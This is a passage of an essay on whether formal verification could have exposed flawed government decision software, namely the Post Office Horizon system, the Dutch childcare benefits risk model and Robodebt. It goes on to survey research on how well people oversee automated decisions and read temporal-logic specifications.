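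One of the faults affected cash sent from one branch to another. When a user confirmed a delivery, the screen did not respond properly, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. In 2015 a delivery of £8,000 appeared in a branch's accounts four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. This incident led to no known prosecution, but it shows how a program can record a debt that nobody owes.

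Fujitsu could have tried to prove the following invariant:

after any number of key presses, the accounts contain each delivery at most once

A verifier would have found a counterexample with two presses. The specification is basic bookkeeping and requires no legal interpretation. But the analyst would have needed the source code, which subpostmasters could not see. Proving all of Horizon correct would probably have been unrealistic in 1999, because it connected thousands of branches over unreliable links. To find faults caused by lost connections, the analyst would also have had to model how the connections fail. It would have been more realistic to prove a few bookkeeping properties of the parts that moved money.

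A tamper-evident log could have exposed remote changes to earlier entries. It would not have helped with the duplicate deliveries, because Horizon itself recorded the false figure. An intact log might even have made that figure more convincing in court.

Subpostmasters also faced a legal obstacle, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew. The Post Office might also have failed to disclose the results of a formal analysis.

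The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that a computer was working properly. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government does not appear to have published a response. Before 1999, a party that relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Returning to that rule would not settle what "properly" means for a system with millions of possible inputs.

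A more useful rule might require prosecutors to disclose known errors and to show that the software could not have produced the disputed figure by itself. For a missing £24,000, they would have to rule out duplicate deliveries, among other things. It is harder to say what a prosecutor should prove about software that outputs a probability. The submission by PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, also covers such software.

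The UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and some are still waiting for their cases to be reviewed. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported complaints in July that the department was reviewing the prosecutions too slowly.

### Dutch childcare benefits: a faulty prediction

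The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits in advance and checks them afterwards. It used a learned risk model to select applications for staff to examine. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. In 2021, it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

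The tax administration or the regulator could have run the same kind of query as for gender in the benefit program, searching for two applicants who differ only in nationality but only one of whom the model selects. They would have needed the trained model and the code that turned its score into a selection. But anyone who saw nationality in the list of inputs would already have had reason to object. The solver could also have found examples of affected applicants, or shown how strongly nationality influenced the score.

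If nationality had not been an input, the model would have passed this test, but it could still have selected far more foreign parents because of other data, such as where they lived. A solver also could not have proved the predictions right, because no formula defines fraud, just as none defines creditworthiness. Results of past investigations are a poor substitute for a formula if officials investigated some groups more than others.

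The most serious harm came after selection, when parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit. Suppose a mother received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove only €900. She might have to repay the full €10,000 because of the missing €100. An analyst could have found this by asking what is the largest repayment that a €100 gap can cause.

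Pointing out the full-repayment rule might have changed the policy, but comparing the rule with the law would not have shown that it was wrong. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. Code that followed that interpretation would have included the rule, and the tax administration could have proved that it applied the rule correctly. Fraud teams also stopped some parents' benefits because the parents used a childcare agency under suspicion, and an analysis of the risk model would not have covered those decisions.

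The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester that attributes such failures to causes including political pressure for strict welfare conditions, limited interest in scrutinising government algorithms, complicated appeals and a lack of legal aid.

### When the institution already knows

Formal analysis would probably have been most useful in Arkansas and for individual faults in Horizon, where the code violated requirements that people could state exactly. In Australia and the Netherlands, it could have shown how a rule would affect people, but officials could have worked that out without it.

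In several cases, people inside the institution already knew about a problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one Australian official intentionally misled another department in 2015, while it was preparing the proposal for Robodebt. A second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. Oregon had written a 30% cut for everyone into its program for allotting care hours. Richardson and colleagues mention some evidence that the state knew of the program's flaws but used it anyway, under pressure to reduce costs.

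After Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, they discussed by email whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. One official eventually argued that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". Appeals were a weak safeguard. People cannot easily appeal against a coding error that the agency itself has not found, and of 196 people who appealed at one point, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds.

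A formal result is harder to suppress if someone outside the agency can obtain it. An Ombudsman with access to the averaging rule and an analyst could have found the student's case without relying on officials' assurances. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing first-instance tribunal decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. Publication would help other people with the same kind of debt.

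These reforms are incomplete. According to BTW Media, a government update in March 2026 still listed work on auditing and the framework for automated decisions as ongoing. Carney concludes that Australians again have adequate ways to correct individual decisions, but that the reforms neglect harm caused by whole systems.

In the United States, Medicaid and the food assistance programme SNAP will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and states are using AI for some of this work. Axios warns that eligible people can lose their benefits because of a small discrepancy between the incomes reported on two applications. If written code makes that comparison, a state could use a solver before launch to find the smallest discrepancy that ends a person's benefits, but officials would still have to decide whether to change the rule.

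## Do people review decisions better when they have formal results?

A proof or a counterexample helps an applicant only if someone understands it and is willing and able to act on it. Researchers have studied how people oversee automated decisions in general and how well they read formal specifications. Most of the results are discouraging, but they give some idea of how to present a solver's findings so that people can use them.

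### How well people oversee automated decisions

People tend to accept a computer's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) treats biases in users' trust as one of two obstacles to effective human control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases, which could happen when they overrule a correct output.

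Adding a reviewer may make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse where the AI outperformed the people and did better where it didn't, perhaps because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than a person working without AI.

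Wilson and colleagues also quote *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), in which Green argues that oversight rules rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do what the rules require. Green says the rules can do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" and let agencies avoid responsibility for the results. In a 2024 report available on Vie publique, France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, describes similar doubts about how much people contribute to decisions that agencies call only "partly automated".

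### Authority, knowledge and time

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise four requirements for successful oversight proposed by Sterz and others. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), the EDPS says operators must be able to override a decision without fear of repercussions. Gaube and colleagues add time and resources to the requirements, and warn that badly designed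 oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

A solver can mainly add to what the overseer knows. It can show a caseworker that the rules did not require a refusal, but she still needs the authority to reverse the refusal and the time to look into the case.

Faas and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. The participants had 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

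### What French benefits staff told researchers

Merigoux and his colleagues interviewed social workers and staff of the French benefits agency about the software that calculates housing benefits. According to a summary published by Könighofer and colleagues, the front-line workers trusted the algorithm completely. More senior staff roughly understood its principles but could not connect what it did with the law behind it. The summary gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it how common these attitudes are.

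The senior staff's difficulty is understandable. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers without access to the agency's code rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing rules. The researchers found that programmers had made choices without anyone noticing, including simplifications of the law, and that nobody in the administration had an overview of this area of law.

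Merigoux recommends giving article-by-article explanations to people outside the agency as well as to its staff, because better-informed complaints could help the agency find faults. This seems wise if front-line staff don't question the results.

At the same seminar, Thomas Hildebrandt presented a formal notation that the Danish public sector already uses widely through a case management system. Specialists in a field map the law onto a graph of which steps may or must follow which, then simulate cases to check whether the graph matches what they intended, without having to read formulas.

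### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

When a solver has proved that a program meets its specification, a person still has to judge whether the specification is right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. They used signal temporal logic, which describes how measurements may change over time. A made-up specification in this style is

G[0,30](distance > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at flag)

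G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", here within the first 30 steps. The formula requires a robot to keep away from its opponents throughout and to reach a flag at some point.

The 62 participants saw robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the robot had to avoid its opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. The formula above fails this test because it does not require the robot to bring the flag home, so only some of the plans that satisfy it win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 cases and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

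Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the terms used for questioning a program after a crash, one such plan shows only that the robot *might* win, while "valid" means that it *would*.

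Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were very confident even when they were wrong, and no less so than when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems easier for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

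The task was artificial, and most participants had only just learned the notation. Even the experts may have had little practice at checking specifications by hand. Still, the bias towards approval also appeared in a more legal setting, Merigoux's test of Catala, where five of the seven law students willing to certify the code had missed the error in it.

### Does it help to work through examples?

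In the follow-up *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 participants to judge whether specifications were valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. One group simply answered. The other two had to work through examples first, drawing three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route that satisfied it before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, software also checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

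| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

The rule about examples may explain part of this result, because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one, which would prove the specification faulty. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification had often drawn routes that did satisfy it, so they understood the formula well enough to follow it but missed a losing route. One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would allow it.

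A solver works this way when it looks for a counterexample. If someone has defined winning exactly, the solver can answer the participants' question without them. Real policies often have aims that nobody has written down. Only a person can then recognise a bad outcome, but a computer can still search for cases worth showing her. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such cases automatically. They also propose testing people whose jobs involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

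### Misreading "always" and "until"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at what people get wrong. The work began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained temporal logic incorrectly and the audience did not notice, though many of them knew something about the subject. The surveys asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) extended the work to more groups. The questions differed between surveys, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

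| Group | Formulas misread | Formulas written wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used temporal logic | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people, mainly from an expert symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students before their first lecture on it | 48% | 66% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose an agency wants payments to continue whenever an applicant appeals:

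G(appeal → payment)

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment. A program that stops the benefit of anyone who appeals in the second month would satisfy it, and a verifier would report a proof.

Many students also misread "until". In this logic, "payment until decision" means that payments continue until there is a decision *and* that a decision will come. About half of the logic students in the table, and nine of 11 in a later class, overlooked the second part. A reviewer who made the same mistake would think the rule allows an appeal to go undecided forever.

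A better notation may reduce such errors. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports that breaking a specification into levels raised accuracy from 65.0% to 86.3% among 20 participants with a scientific or technical background. But the researchers excluded people who answered too many questions wrongly, so the general public would probably do worse with either notation.

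### Asking about cases instead of formulas

In the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, people found it easiest to say whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. At the symposium, 8% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% of the translations into English. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that hides the formula from the user, who accepts or rejects example runs instead. The software discards every candidate formula that conflicts with those choices. For a delivery robot, the user might accept a run in which the robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and reject one in which both happen at the same moment.

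The same approach would suit the benefit program. Suppose an analyst has two drafts of the income rule, one refusing applicants who earn more than 1,500 and one refusing those who earn 1,500 or more. A solver can find the only income on which the drafts differ, and the analyst can ask a caseworker whether someone who earns exactly 1,500 should get the benefit. The caseworker can look this up in the regulations without learning any logic.

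If every answer ruled out half of the remaining candidate formulas, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million. Real questions rarely divide the candidates so evenly. A single wrong answer discards the correct formula, so it would be sensible to ask two people each important question separately.

### Which decisions should a person check?

A solver can also help to choose which finished decisions a person looks at. The benefit program has refused an applicant with 30 months of residence and a recorded income of 1,520. If such figures are often wrong by up to 50, the agency can ask whether an error of that size could have caused the refusal:

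Π(i′, 30, d′) ∧ 1470 ≤ i′ ≤ 1570 ∧ d′ ≠ refuse

The solver returns *sat*, so someone should check the applicant's payslips. For an income of 1,800 and the same margin, it returns *unsat*, so checking for small errors would waste time.

Other decisions also deserve attention. The solver can find cases in which two readings of the law give different results, the encoded law allows either outcome, or an applicant was refused only because of a learned risk score. Any case in which the solver ran out of time should also go to a person.

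But a solver selects cases using only what someone has encoded, so it can be badly wrong about which decisions are safe. Suppose the input code treats an applicant's annual income of 12,000 as a monthly income. No small error in that figure could change the refusal, so the solver would rank the case among the last to check. A caseworker who saw the application form would notice the mistake at once. The agency therefore also needs to review a random sample of all decisions. If 2% of decisions were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one wrong decision about 64% of the time.

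Neither method replaces a check of the program as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which specialists look for patterns across many cases and change the system. Caseworkers who each see one file may miss a coding error that affects everyone with the same illness. A solver is probably more useful to the specialists, who can use a counterexample to correct the program for everyone.

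### Reducing review in stages

An agency can start by reviewing every decision and relax the checks as it gains experience. Suppose a health authority lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

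The list limits how much harm a mistake can do, and ordinary code could guarantee that it is followed. No such guarantee is available for the medical judgement of whether a patient has acne, so it makes sense to concentrate the physicians' time on that judgement.

Physicians can find common mistakes by reviewing the first 500 patients, but not rare ones. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 170 prescriptions are wrong. This assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the physicians notice every error. If automation bias made them miss half the errors, the limit would be about 1 in 84.

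Moving to the next stage after a fixed number of patients is simple, but reaching that number is weak evidence about the remaining risk. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) recommends matching oversight to the level of risk, with more formal and robust processes where people's rights are at high risk. By that standard, a benefits agency might keep requiring a person to approve every refusal but review only a sample of grants, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food. It should also return to full review when the program changes, because the earlier results apply to the old version. If the change is in written rules, a solver could narrow that review by finding the applicants whom the two versions treat differently.

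### When "proved" ends the review

Green's objection applies to formal results too. An agency could cite a proof to justify employing fewer reviewers or dismissing complaints, even though the proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A caseworker who sees "verified" next to a refusal may also stop looking for errors.

Participants in the temporal logic experiments were not told that a specification had been proved correct, so the experiments did not measure this effect. But research on explanations gives reason to worry. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of studies in which people performed extremely poorly with explained AI, even when they reported more understanding and trust. They also cite work by Buçinca and others in which making users engage with a decision reduced their over-reliance on AI, although users disliked it. An agency could apply this by having the caseworker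 record her own view before she sees the solver's result.

The wording of the result may also matter. For the applicant whose annual income was entered as a monthly figure, the screen could show "Refusal proved correct" or "If this person earns 12,000 a month, the rules require a refusal. Nobody has checked the income." Both describe the same proof, but the second shows the caseworker that she still needs to check the income.

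An experiment with working caseworkers or lawyers could show whether that would help. The published evaluations of soid's interface do not include one, and the law students who tested Catala read code without any results from a solver. An agency could run such a test on old files with known errors, showing some caseworkers the solver's results in one wording, some in the other and some not at all. It could then count the errors each group finds and the correct decisions it overturns.
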